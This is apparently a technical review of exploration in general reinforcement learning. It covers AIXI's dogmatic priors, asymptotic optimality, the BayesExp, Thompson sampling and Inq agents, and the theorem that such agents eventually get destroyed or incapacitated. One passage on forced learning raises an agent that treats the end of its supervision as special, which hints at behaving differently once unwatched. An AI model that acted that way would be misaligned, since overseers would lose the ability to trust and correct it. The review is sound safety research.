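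When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, its total number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the universal machine used to measure complexity changes that complexity by at most a fixed amount, so it can add only a limited number of errors, even over an infinite future.

Hutter showed in 2000 that an agent choosing actions can make far more errors than a predictor. Suppose an agent has 1,024 buttons and only one pays a reward, so specifying the right button takes 10 bits. A predictor of a binary sequence that gives the true rule a weight of 1 in 1,024 makes at most 10 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The agent may have to press 1,023 wrong buttons, because each press eliminates only one. With 20 bits, the limit is 20 errors for the predictor and about a million for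 the agent. Hutter concluded that no useful limit on an agent's errors depends on the complexity of the environment alone, but he still expected AIXI to find the button eventually.

With some machines, AIXI has no reason to explore. Leike and Hutter also constructed an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about a fixed number m of steps. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All strings of m bits are equally likely, so pressing "left" has the same prospects as pressing "right", and every policy is optimal. The agent's choices then depend only on how it breaks ties. The construction works only for the chosen m, and if the agent lives longer, its preferences return.

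The dogmatic prior has no such time limit, and it requires only a small change to the machine. A program written for the original machine needs at most 7 additional bits to run on the dogmatic one when ε = 0.01, and at most 10 when ε = 0.001. A translator in the other direction must describe the original machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is a simple policy such as "always use A". Requiring short translators therefore doesn't exclude dogmatic machines, and researchers have been studying since 2015 whether some other criterion could.

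Those 7 bits would barely affect a predictor. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that a sequence will consist only of zeros from tomorrow on. If that is wrong, a 1 will arrive sooner or later, and the predictor can't prevent it. The belief will then drop to zero, and the predictor will have lost little. The dogmatic agent's belief is equally strong, and a single observation would also refute it, but that observation comes only after an action that the belief stops the agent from taking.

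## 2011 to 2020: forcing agents to explore, and what it costs

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior if something other than expected reward makes it take the actions it expects to be catastrophic. Between 2011 and 2019, AI theorists designed several agents that explore this way and proved that they eventually act about as well as possible in a very wide range of environments. In 2020, the researchers who designed the last of these agents proved that this much exploration is also enough to destroy an agent in a dangerous environment.

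### Two standards of eventual success

Lattimore and Hutter gave strong and weak asymptotic optimality their formal definitions. Write Δ_t for the policy's shortfall at step t, V*_μ − V_μ(π). In every environment μ of the class, strong optimality requires

Δ_t → 0 as t → ∞,

and weak optimality requires this only of the average:

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n) / n → 0 as n → ∞.

Where chance plays a part, these limits must hold with probability 1.

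*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy that illustrates the difference. A slot machine has one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. The agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. The shortfall is at least 1 − γ at every bad pull, however late, so the policy is not strongly optimal. But only 20 of the first million pulls are bad, and the average shortfall goes to zero.

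In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter studied both standards for all computable environments without randomness. They proved that no policy is strongly optimal there, by an argument much like the one against AIXI. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the weight in the agent's discounted sum, so an agent that begins 29 "downs" in a row has a shortfall of at least 1/8. A strongly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop making such runs. A second environment is identical until after the last such run, but from then on, 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows. The agent never discovers this, so it collects at most 0.5 when it could get about 0.75.

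No policy that a deterministic program can compute is even weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the program and give a reward of 0 for the action the policy picks and 1 for any other. The agent then gets 0 at every step when it could get 1.

Some agents are so farsighted that no policy is weakly optimal for them. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any step t half of the remaining weight lies on the next t steps, so the agent's horizon grows as fast as its age. Finding a hidden reward might take as many steps of exploration as the agent has already lived. An agent that repeatedly explores for that long loses a fixed share of its value on average, and one that stops may miss the reward.

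Weak optimality is possible with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent begins a burst of random actions at step k with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts log k steps. Otherwise, it goes through a fixed list of environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. In its first million steps it makes about 14 bursts, which take up fewer than 100 steps in total. But the bursts never stop and their length grows without limit, so any given sequence of actions eventually appears in one of them.

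The delay can be very long. If the agent had to rely on random bursts to produce 29 "downs" in a row, it would typically need a number of steps with about 20,000 digits.

### Why single random actions are not enough

A simpler and very common method is ε-greedy exploration. At step t, the agent takes a random action with probability ε_t and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε_t = 1/t, the agent explores infinitely often, even though the probability of exploring at each step falls to zero.

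This agent can miss anything that takes more than one unpromising step to find. The expected number of times that it explores at two consecutive steps is

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … = 1,

so in an infinite life it expects to do this only once.

It can also miss rare opportunities, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, then on average the agent explores at only one of those steps (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), and with probability 0.29 it never does. Even if the designers make the exploration rate fall more slowly, the agent can still miss a door that opens more rarely. An agent that misses the door can still be weakly optimal, because the door affects its value only around a share of steps that shrinks to zero, but it can't be strongly optimal.

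These problems disappear in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where an agent that explores well can try each action in each state repeatedly. But in many tasks, no state occurs twice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to the same state.

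### Exploring where there is something to learn

Instead of exploring by the clock, an agent can explore when it expects to learn something. The standard measure is information gain, the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

information gain = Σ w_after(ν) × ln( w_after(ν) / w_before(ν) ),

where w(ν) is the agent's probability for environment ν. In the A/B example with p = 0.95, trying B would settle the question, and the expected gain is

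−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199.

Using A has an expected gain of 0. Unlike a falling exploration rate, the 0.199 does not shrink while the agent waits.

Information gain is a better guide to exploration than surprise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared agents that seek improbable observations with agents that seek information. A source of random noise can trap an agent of the first kind forever, since each new signal is improbable. An information-seeking agent moves on once it has learned that the source is random, because the noise then offers no more information. One information-seeking agent found a source of reward within 36 steps, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of its maze by step 440.

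BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter presented in 2014, combines an information seeker with a Bayes-optimal agent. It normally maximises expected reward, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn over its horizon if it acted only to learn. It explores for a whole horizon whenever this amount exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes this as exploring in bursts when the agent's beliefs suggest that the time is right. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

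Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, makes an agent explore without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a whole horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and gains experience with the best policy for it. If the agent draws an environment in which another policy would do even better, it tries that policy and usually finds that it doesn't.

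The third agent, Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 paper. At every step, it explores with a probability that increases with how much it expects to learn.

All three agents test the belief that keeps a Bayes-optimal agent away from B. The table assumes that BayesExp uses a threshold of 1/t at step t, and that Inq explores for one step with probability equal to the expected information gain.

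| Belief that B is a trap | Expected information from trying B | BayesExp starts exploring at step | Thompson sampling tries B, chance per draw | Inq tries B, chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 6 | 0.05 | at least 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 18 | 0.01 | at least 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.0079 | 127 | 0.001 | at least 0.0079 |

A stronger fear delays the test but cannot prevent it. A dogmatic prior cannot prevent it either, because it always leaves some probability that departing from the policy is harmless. But the table would be the same whether or not B is a trap, because the two environments look identical until the agent uses B. If 0.95 is the correct probability, 95 out of 100 such agents end up in the trap.

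Thompson sampling explores more selectively than BayesExp. Suppose the agent knew that B, if harmless, would give only 0.3. BayesExp would still test B because it would learn something, but Thompson sampling would not, because B isn't the best action in either environment. Leaving the belief about B untested would not reduce the agent's reward.

Thompson sampling can still explore far too much by Bayesian standards. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with one safe arm that pays slightly less than 1 and many others, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.995 and there are 100 others. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe arm and loses 0.5 over its first hundred steps, compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling draws only environments in which one of the other arms is best, so it tries about 50 arms before it finds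 the right one. It loses about 50, even if it draws a new environment at every step.

### How Inq escapes the 2011 result

Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that for Thompson sampling the expected value of Δ_t goes to zero. The agent could still make large mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. They also showed that the agent is not strongly optimal, but left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later classed it as weakly optimal.

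In their counterexample, the agent earns 0.5 per step at home. It can also walk two steps without reward to a place that might, from some unknown time onwards, hold a reward of 1. An agent using Thompson sampling sets out infinitely often, because it can always draw an environment in which the reward has just appeared. If the reward does not exist, the agent should turn back after the first step, but it walks on because it has committed to the environment it drew. At γ = 0.99 the loss is only about 0.005, but it is just as large on the thousandth trip as on the first.

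Inq avoids this by never committing itself. It considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. For each of these it takes the next exploratory action with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant that sets how curious the agent is. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. To complete an expedition, Inq must choose it again at every step. For three steps, the chance of this is at most (1/36)³, or one in 46,656. That is inefficient, but at any moment Inq is likely to go straight back to collecting reward, so its value does not collapse each time it begins to explore.

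The proof of strong optimality assumes that the prior has finite entropy. This entropy is the information the agent would expect to gain from learning the whole truth, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If the expected information from some expedition exceeded a fixed positive level infinitely often, Inq would complete that expedition infinitely often and learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. So the expected information from every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. When even the most informative course of action would teach the agent almost nothing, its forecasts over any fixed number of steps are accurate for all courses of action, including those it does not take, so it can pick the best one.

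This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which concerns deterministic policies. The argument about "up" and "down" needs a last run of 29 "downs", after which the environment can contain a reward the agent never finds. A deterministic agent has to make a last run because each run is certain to lower the agent's value. An agent that randomises can let the probability of a run tend to zero and still make infinitely many runs.

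Besides randomisation, the proof needs three assumptions. The true environment must be computable, so that it has positive weight in the prior. The prior must have finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues ensure by making an environment's weight fall slightly faster than usual as its complexity grows. And the agent's horizon must stay bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor. They suspect that strong optimality is impossible without a bounded horizon, since an agent that looks further and further ahead may always need to know more than it has learned. They note that Inq is not computable, and that no computable policy, even a random one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

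Exploration can fade away in these results because there are finitely many actions and no reward exceeds 1. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes an environment with infinitely many actions and unlimited rewards, where an agent cannot be optimal if it always explores or if it ever stops exploring for good. It conjectures that, for certain parameter values, the best agent explores half the time forever.

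### Performance in grid-worlds, with and without traps

Aslanides and colleagues compared simplified versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 grid-world, a maze of square cells. A single dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The agent lost 1 for each ordinary step and 10 for each bump into a wall. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 but could plan only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per decision. The results are averages over 50 runs.

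The Bayes-optimal agent practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps, but it still did better than Thompson sampling, which is the one with the guarantee. Each environment that Thompson sampling draws places the dispenser in a particular cell, so the agent goes there and waits. If that cell is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond its planning horizon and the agent does nothing useful. The Bayes-optimal agent spreads its belief over all unvisited cells and keeps moving. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per decision, because planning for one environment takes less computation than planning for a mixture.

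Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the comparison in 2019, again with 50 runs and a planning horizon of six. In 10 × 10 mazes, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. In 20 × 20 mazes, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, which had to search a larger area with the same short-sighted planner. These experiments barely test the theorems, which concern unlimited planning and infinite time. Nothing in the mazes could permanently harm the agent either.

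In 2020 the same researchers put traps in the maze. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. An agent has a 33% chance of avoiding every trap if it enters five unknown cells, and about a 1% chance if it enters twenty. Over 20 runs, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor, did better than all three.

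### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen and colleagues proved that the outcome is general and does not depend on the maze having so many traps. Their theorem has one condition, the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not receive close to the maximum for nearly all of its horizon. An agent that did would have nothing better to look for and could stop exploring.

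The theorem also depends on a precise definition of when an agent can cause an event. An event E is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause E with probability above some ε > 0. Both k and ε must be the same every time. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

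By the theorem, if a strongly optimal agent is in an environment without heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, in that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a situation that takes up a positive share of all steps.

To see why, imagine a delivery robot that passes a quarry every day. Driving over the edge destroys it with probability 1/2. Suppose the robot is strongly optimal but goes over the edge only a finite number of times, perhaps never. Consider a second computable environment that is like the real one, except that the next drive over the edge brings a reward of 1 forever. The robot never makes that drive, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second, it could achieve a value of 1 on any day by driving over the edge.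 By the No Heaven assumption, the value of its actual policy stays below 1 by some margin, so its shortfall never disappears. That contradicts strong optimality, which must hold in every computable environment. The robot must therefore drive over the edge again and again for as long as it can.

Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and they prove it for plans of any fixed length. The rest is arithmetic. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the probability that n separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most

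(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which goes to zero. For the robot, it is about one in a thousand after ten drives. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.37 after a hundred attempts and 0.00004 after a thousand.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is eventually destroyed or eventually loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who may not have a pen. Losing access to a single danger can be welcome, as when someone puts a fence around the quarry, but the theorem covers all routes to destruction at once, including those the fence leaves open.

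The researchers deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect anything, or that a particular person who read the agent's history would call the agent destroyed. The theorem holds for any event, so it also applies to harm the agent could do to others.

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all behave this way even if the No Heaven assumption is false. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. An agent that explores as slowly as the one from 2011 might survive far longer than any machine lasts, but its guaranteed eventual success would then be just as far off.

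### Why the loss does not count

An agent can be both optimal and destroyed because V*_μ is the best value it can still reach from where it is. Once the agent is in a trap, the best value it can reach is 0 and it gets 0, so its shortfall is 0. The table compares an agent that never tries a harmless B with one that tries a real trap at the first step.

| | Shortfall at step 1 | Shortfall at every later step | Regret after 1,000 steps |
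|---|---|---|---|
| B is harmless, agent never tries it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 |
| B is a trap, agent tries it at once | 0.6 | 0 | 600 |

The cautious agent never meets the standard of asymptotic optimality, but the trapped agent meets it from the second step onwards. Under this standard, a false alarm is a permanent error and a fatal false reassurance is a single mistake. The trapped agent does worse than the cautious one when they are judged by regret, which compares each agent with the best policy from the beginning.

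Researchers who used the criterion already knew this. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, and they thought the problem was unavoidable outside ergodic environments. Cohen and colleagues made the same point in 2019 about an agent that "commits suicide" at the first step. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a well-known flaw and one reason researchers usually assume ergodicity.

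Researchers kept asymptotic optimality as their criterion for lack of a better one. Leike examined eight notions of optimality for general environments and found that only asymptotic optimality was achievable, demanding and independent of the prior. Some of the others were impossible to achieve, some depended on the prior, and every policy satisfied Pareto optimality. It would be better to guarantee that average regret goes to zero, but no agent can do so in an environment with traps.

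Leike and colleagues proved such a guarantee for recoverable environments, under mild conditions on the discounting. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one loses almost nothing in value when t is large. In such environments, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has an average regret that goes to zero. For all other environments, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues conclude in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

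### How much an agent would have to know

The obvious objection to the 2020 theorem is that it requires too much of the agent. The robot has to drive into the quarry because it must do well even in a world where the next fall leads to paradise, and nobody believes in such a world. People don't test whether the laws of physics will change tomorrow, and an agent with good reason to rule out strange environments need not test for them either. The proof fails if the class of environments excludes those in which a further attempt suddenly pays off.

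The objection is correct, but it helps less than one might hope. The earlier agent that considers only two environments, one where B is harmless and one where B is a trap, knows nearly everything about its world, and in neither environment does a paradise appear after the hundredth attempt. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it must use B at some point with probability 1, since otherwise it might forgo 0.3 forever in the harmless one. The environments look the same until it does, so it must also use B when B is a trap. Narrowing the class saves the agent from trying everything over and over, but a single attempt is enough to ruin it, so it is protected only if it knows whether B is a trap before trying it.

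In reply to the objection, Cohen accepts that an agent can be confident about the laws of physics, but argues that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice. The agent can forgo some knowledge, and with it some policies that may be very good, or it can risk destruction. A society makes the first choice when it slows down a branch of science because a discovery might be catastrophic. AIXI does the same when it stops exploring because of the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable.

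An agent could take a middle course and explore only where it is sure that it can undo its mistakes. Similarly, someone who tries an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is confident that it won't be poisonous. Such exploration can correct many errors at little risk. It cannot correct a false belief that some mistake would be permanent, because the agent uses that belief to judge which experiments are safe.

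## From 2015: whether a better prior would solve the problem

An agent that explores only where it is sure it can undo its mistakes relies on its beliefs about which mistakes are permanent, and those beliefs begin with its prior. An obvious response to the 2015 theorem on dogmatic priors is that the agent's only flaw is its prior. On this view, a Bayes-optimal agent with a reasonable prior doesn't need forced exploration, because it is right not to test whatever it leaves untested.

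### The case for trusting a good prior

Suppose two theories of physics fit every observation so far. One experiment would tell them apart, but it would destroy the world if the first theory is true. Life without the experiment is worth 0.6 per step, and the knowledge would raise this to 0.61. If p is the probability of the first theory, the experiment is worthwhile only if

0.61(1 − p) > 0.6, that is, if p < 1/61.

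Both theories fit past observations equally well, so those observations cannot determine p, and the decision depends on the prior. Someone with p = 0.1 should never run the experiment, while someone with p at one in a million should run it at once.

A prior can make an agent willing to try an unfamiliar dish but cautious about the physics experiment, whereas a fixed exploration rate treats the two alike. Agents that explore wherever there is something to learn do no better. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* objects that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it "knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

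A good prior also lets an agent learn about one action from evidence about others. Suppose an agent regards B as one of a family of similar actions, and initially considers every possible share of traps in the family equally likely. After n members of the family have proved harmless, its probability that the next one is a trap is 1/(n + 2). This starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 after two harmless actions, so the agent then tries B. The agent with p = 0.95 stays locked in because it treats B as unrelated to anything it has seen.

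Leike and Hutter attribute part of the problem to discounting. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough, so it relies on its prior and keeps the prior's biases. This explains why AIXI stops visiting the corridor, but it doesn't explain the refusal to try B, which is the same at every discount factor. The prior does seem to cause that refusal.

In 2020, Michael Cohen proved a theorem showing that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. He agrees that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less disastrously, but points out that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. The proposal's value therefore depends on how well it specifies which priors are reasonable.

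### The search for a natural machine

AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine that runs the programs, so one could try to single out a "natural" machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the usual reply to worries about this dependence, which is that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate. The reply works for a predictor, but an agent that avoids B collects no data about B, so it needs the right machine from the start.

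In 2010, Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt to find one. He considered how likely one universal machine is to simulate another when it runs a random program. Short simulating programs are more likely to come up by chance, so a machine that others can simulate easily gets a high probability. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged, those probabilities could weight the machines without anyone having to choose a preferred machine.

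Müller found that no stationary distribution exists. A simpler walk shows how that can happen. Someone who moves one place left or right along an endless line after each coin toss has about a 0.8% chance of being back at the start after 10,000 tosses, and about 0.08% after a million. The chance of being at any other given place shrinks in the same way, so no fixed set of probabilities describes where the walker ends up.

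A more modest proposal is to accept any machine that is close to an ordinary reference machine, meaning that each can run the other's programs after a short translation. Leike and Hutter worked out upper bounds on the length of these translations for the two machines used in their proofs.

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | What a translator in the other direction must describe |
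|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | m | The ordinary machine and m |
| Dogmatic prior for a policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | The ordinary machine, π and ε |

The indifference prior fails the test in the first column for any long-lived agent, because a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 bits. The dogmatic prior for "always use A" passes both tests, requiring 7 bits at ε = 0.01.

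Allowing fewer bits does not solve this. Even if the rule allows only one extra bit, ordinary programs keep at least half of their original weight, and a machine's designer can put the other half on an environment in which B leads to hell. The agent then values B at no more than 0.45 and stays with A. A rule strict enough to prevent this would allow no extra bits, which amounts to choosing the reference machine in advance. Leike and Hutter observe that requiring short translators only moves the problem to that choice.

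Perhaps the reference machine could be a common programming language such as C++ or Python, since neither was designed to make agents expect catastrophe. If a clause that punishes every departure from "always use A" adds 20 bits to a program, the environment with the clause gets about a millionth of the weight of the one without it.

This is persuasive if the agent already has a good account of what B does and the catastrophe is an addition to it, but less so if B is entirely unfamiliar. In that case, the agent compares two programs, one in which B gives 0.9 forever and one in which B gives 0 forever. If they are equally long, p is 1/2 and the agent refuses B. If the trap's program is one bit longer, p is exactly 1/3 and the agent is indifferent. It tries B only if the trap takes at least two more bits to describe, but "0 forever" is a simple outcome.

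Simple outcomes may even tend to be bad ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue this for Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. They consider a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. Apart from the code that all such programs share, a Python program needs only 12 symbols to specify that every cell is random at every moment. Specifying a pleasant city would presumably take many more. They expect the same in all commonly used languages, though one can construct a language in which the best possible city is the simplest state. They call such languages pathological, and leave open whether there is a fundamental reason why simple states are rarely desirable.

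Their argument concerns the state of a world, not the effects of an untried action, but it still counts against the hope that a preference for short programs will make an agent suitably unafraid of the unknown. An ordinary programming language would probably rule out the extreme fear that a dogmatic prior produces, but the A/B agent can get stuck with much less fear than that.

### A period of forced learning

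Another remedy is to start with an imperfect prior and correct it with evidence. The agent's operators first override its controls for a while and make it do many different things. The agent updates its prior on what it observes, then chooses its own actions as an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent.

Against the dogmatic prior of 2015, this works immediately, because a single forced departure that brings any reward refutes the threat of hell.

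A second argument for such a period applies even to a perfect prior. A real agent has limited computing power and can't immediately work out everything its prior implies. Early on, it acts on a rough approximation, so it may need supervised experience until the approximation improves.

But no finite period of forced behaviour rules out every catastrophic hypothesis. Suppose the operators force 10,000 steps of varied behaviour. One possible environment is harmless during those steps, whatever the agent does, but sends it to hell if it departs from π afterwards. Every observation from the forced period is as probable in this environment as in one that stays harmless, so if the prior put odds of 99 to 1 on the delayed hell, the odds are still 99 to 1 when the agent takes over. A program for this environment needs little more than the number 10,000 and the original threat. A longer period doesn't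 help in general, because for every length there is another environment in which the threat starts later.

Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how the prior distributes its weight over starting dates. Suppose the agent is certain that B becomes a trap at some step, and gives step n a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). If the agent has used B safely for 10,000 steps, the chance that the trap begins at the next step is 1 in 10,002. With γ = 0.99, one more use of B gains 0.003, and the expected loss is below 0.0001. So the agent keeps using B for now, even though it is sure that B will eventually become a trap. Forced learning fails only if the prior gives special weight to the date on which supervision ends. There is no obvious reason for an ordinary prior to do so, although an agent that knows it is supervised might well consider that date special.

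The opposite error is harder to remove. A prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would force the agent to test this, so the belief survives the forced period, and the agent may later act on it. Because operators can only force actions they consider safe, forced learning can correct the agent's false alarms about actions the operators know to be harmless. It can't correct false alarms the operators share, or false reassurance about actions they would never permit.

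That restriction also makes the method safer than BayesExp or Thompson sampling. The operators choose the experiments based on what they know, whereas those agents choose experiments based on their own uncertainty. If the operators wrongly believe an action is safe and force the agent to take it, the agent still falls into the trap.

### When a departure is bad news

The agents discussed so far are uncertain only about their environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are also uncertain about themselves. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that covers both the environment and the agent's own policy. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and can treat its actions as evidence about the world it is in.

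This way of reasoning is appealing when, for example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agent's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

The same reasoning can produce a new kind of fear. Consider a robot that believes its controls have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, and that a failure ends all reward forever, whatever the robot then does. It also believes that a faulty robot leaves its usual route half the time, while a sound robot does so once in 100,000 steps. The robot has no fear of the other route as such. But if it were to leave its own, the probability of a fault would be

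(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00001) = 0.98.

It therefore values leaving at no more than 0.02. If the route gives a reward of 0.6 and γ is 0.99, it values staying at about 0.57, because it takes staying as evidence that it has no fault. The robot never leaves, so it never discovers that robots without the fault can leave their routes and do well. An ordinary agent with the same estimate of the fault rate would treat its choice as independent of the fault, so it would switch if the other route offered a reward of 0.9.

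The general result holds for any true environment, any number of agents and any set of deterministic policies. There is always some set of beliefs that makes each agent's policy its best choice and that nothing the agents observe contradicts. What happens on the path of play doesn't limit what an agent may expect elsewhere, least of all about rewards. As with the 2015 theorem, the proof shows that such beliefs exist, but not that a sensible prior would contain them.

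*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves the same result for ordinary agents. An ordinary agent can believe that a departure causes low reward, while an embedded agent believes that the departure reveals it. Ordinary agents can already get stuck in any deterministic policy, so an agent's uncertainty about itself doesn't add to the policies in which it can get stuck. But that uncertainty does make a good prior harder to specify. An engineer could exclude from the robot's prior every environment in which leaving the route does any damage, and the robot would still refuse to leave.

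Another example in the same work shows that a false belief of this kind can be useful. Two ordinary agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the next reward. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. Let m be the probability, under its other hypotheses, that an opponent who is always betrayed will always betray. Both agents settle on cooperation if α is above m/(1 + m), which is 0.2 when m = 0.25. The copying hypothesis is false, because the opponent is a separate agent, and a single betrayal would bring a higher next reward. Neither agent ever finds this out, and both get more reward than they would if they knew the truth.

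### Whose prior should judge the agent

We can call an agent's prior bad only by judging it against another standard, because a Bayes-optimal agent is always beyond criticism by its own prior. In their work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues argue that a prior supplied by a designer is part of the agent, so it needs evaluation too. They therefore judge the agent by the uncertainty of the designer or a third party.

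The designer can be uncertain for two reasons. They may not know how the world works, or they may not yet have had time to write down the relevant facts and preferences, even though they could in principle. The paper calls the second kind specification uncertainty, and it explains how a knowledgeable designer can build an agent with a foolish prior.

The table applies the designer's standard to the A/B example.

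| Agent's probability that B is a trap | Designer's probability | Agent's choice | Value by the agent's prior | Value by the designer's prior | Best value by the designer's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.855 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | B | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.6 |

Both agents are Bayes-optimal. The designer thinks the cautious agent loses 0.255 and the bold agent loses nearly everything. The designer and the cautious agent agree on A's value and disagree only about the alternative, so a record of the cautious agent's rewards cannot show which of them is right.

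Marklund and colleagues also propose a scale for how bad an outcome is. Its upper end is the baseline value, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The lower end is the orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

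Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the orthogonal value is 0. The bold agent's 0.045 is catastrophic to degree 0.91. The cautious agent is above the baseline, so by this measure it does no harm, however much better B would have been. If the baseline were 0.7, its 0.6 would count as harmful, to degree 0.14. A designer who worries mainly about disasters has good reason to prefer this scale to regret, which counts every opportunity the cautious agent misses.

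A designer who wants to repair a prior also has to find out what it is, and behaviour is an unreliable guide. An expected-reward maximiser multiplies probabilities by values, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. An agent with p = 0.95 makes the same choice between A and B as an agent with p = 0.5 that considers the loss from a trap 19 times as great. New evidence about B would multiply both agents' odds by the same factor, so their choices would still match. The designer can't tell from an agent's choices whether it has a mistaken belief or overestimates how bad the trap is.

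A better prior solves the problem when the designer knows more than the agent. A designer with good grounds for p = 0.05 can replace the agent's 0.95, and the agent will use B without forced exploration. But the designer's 0.05 must be based on something, such as a theory that covers B, experience with similar actions or reports from people who have tried B. A designer who has none of these and also starts from 0.95 will, using that prior, give the cautious agent a perfect score even if B is harmless.

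## From 2019: learning about danger from a mentor

A designer who knows that B is harmless may still be unable to write that knowledge into a prior, because much of what people know is complicated and partly intuitive. Kosoy argues that the agent needs such knowledge, and proposes that it learn from someone who already has it.

The argument uses the two environments in which the safe and fatal actions are swapped. If an algorithm begins with a particular one of these actions with probability q, it loses almost all the reward with probability 1 − q in the environment where that action is safe, and with probability q in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so if the safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the expected regret over T steps is about T/2 or more in one of the environments. No algorithm can therefore have sublinear regret in both, meaning regret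 that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

### Doing only what the mentor might do

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either choose an action itself at each step or delegate the choice to a mentor (Kosoy says "advisor"). The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

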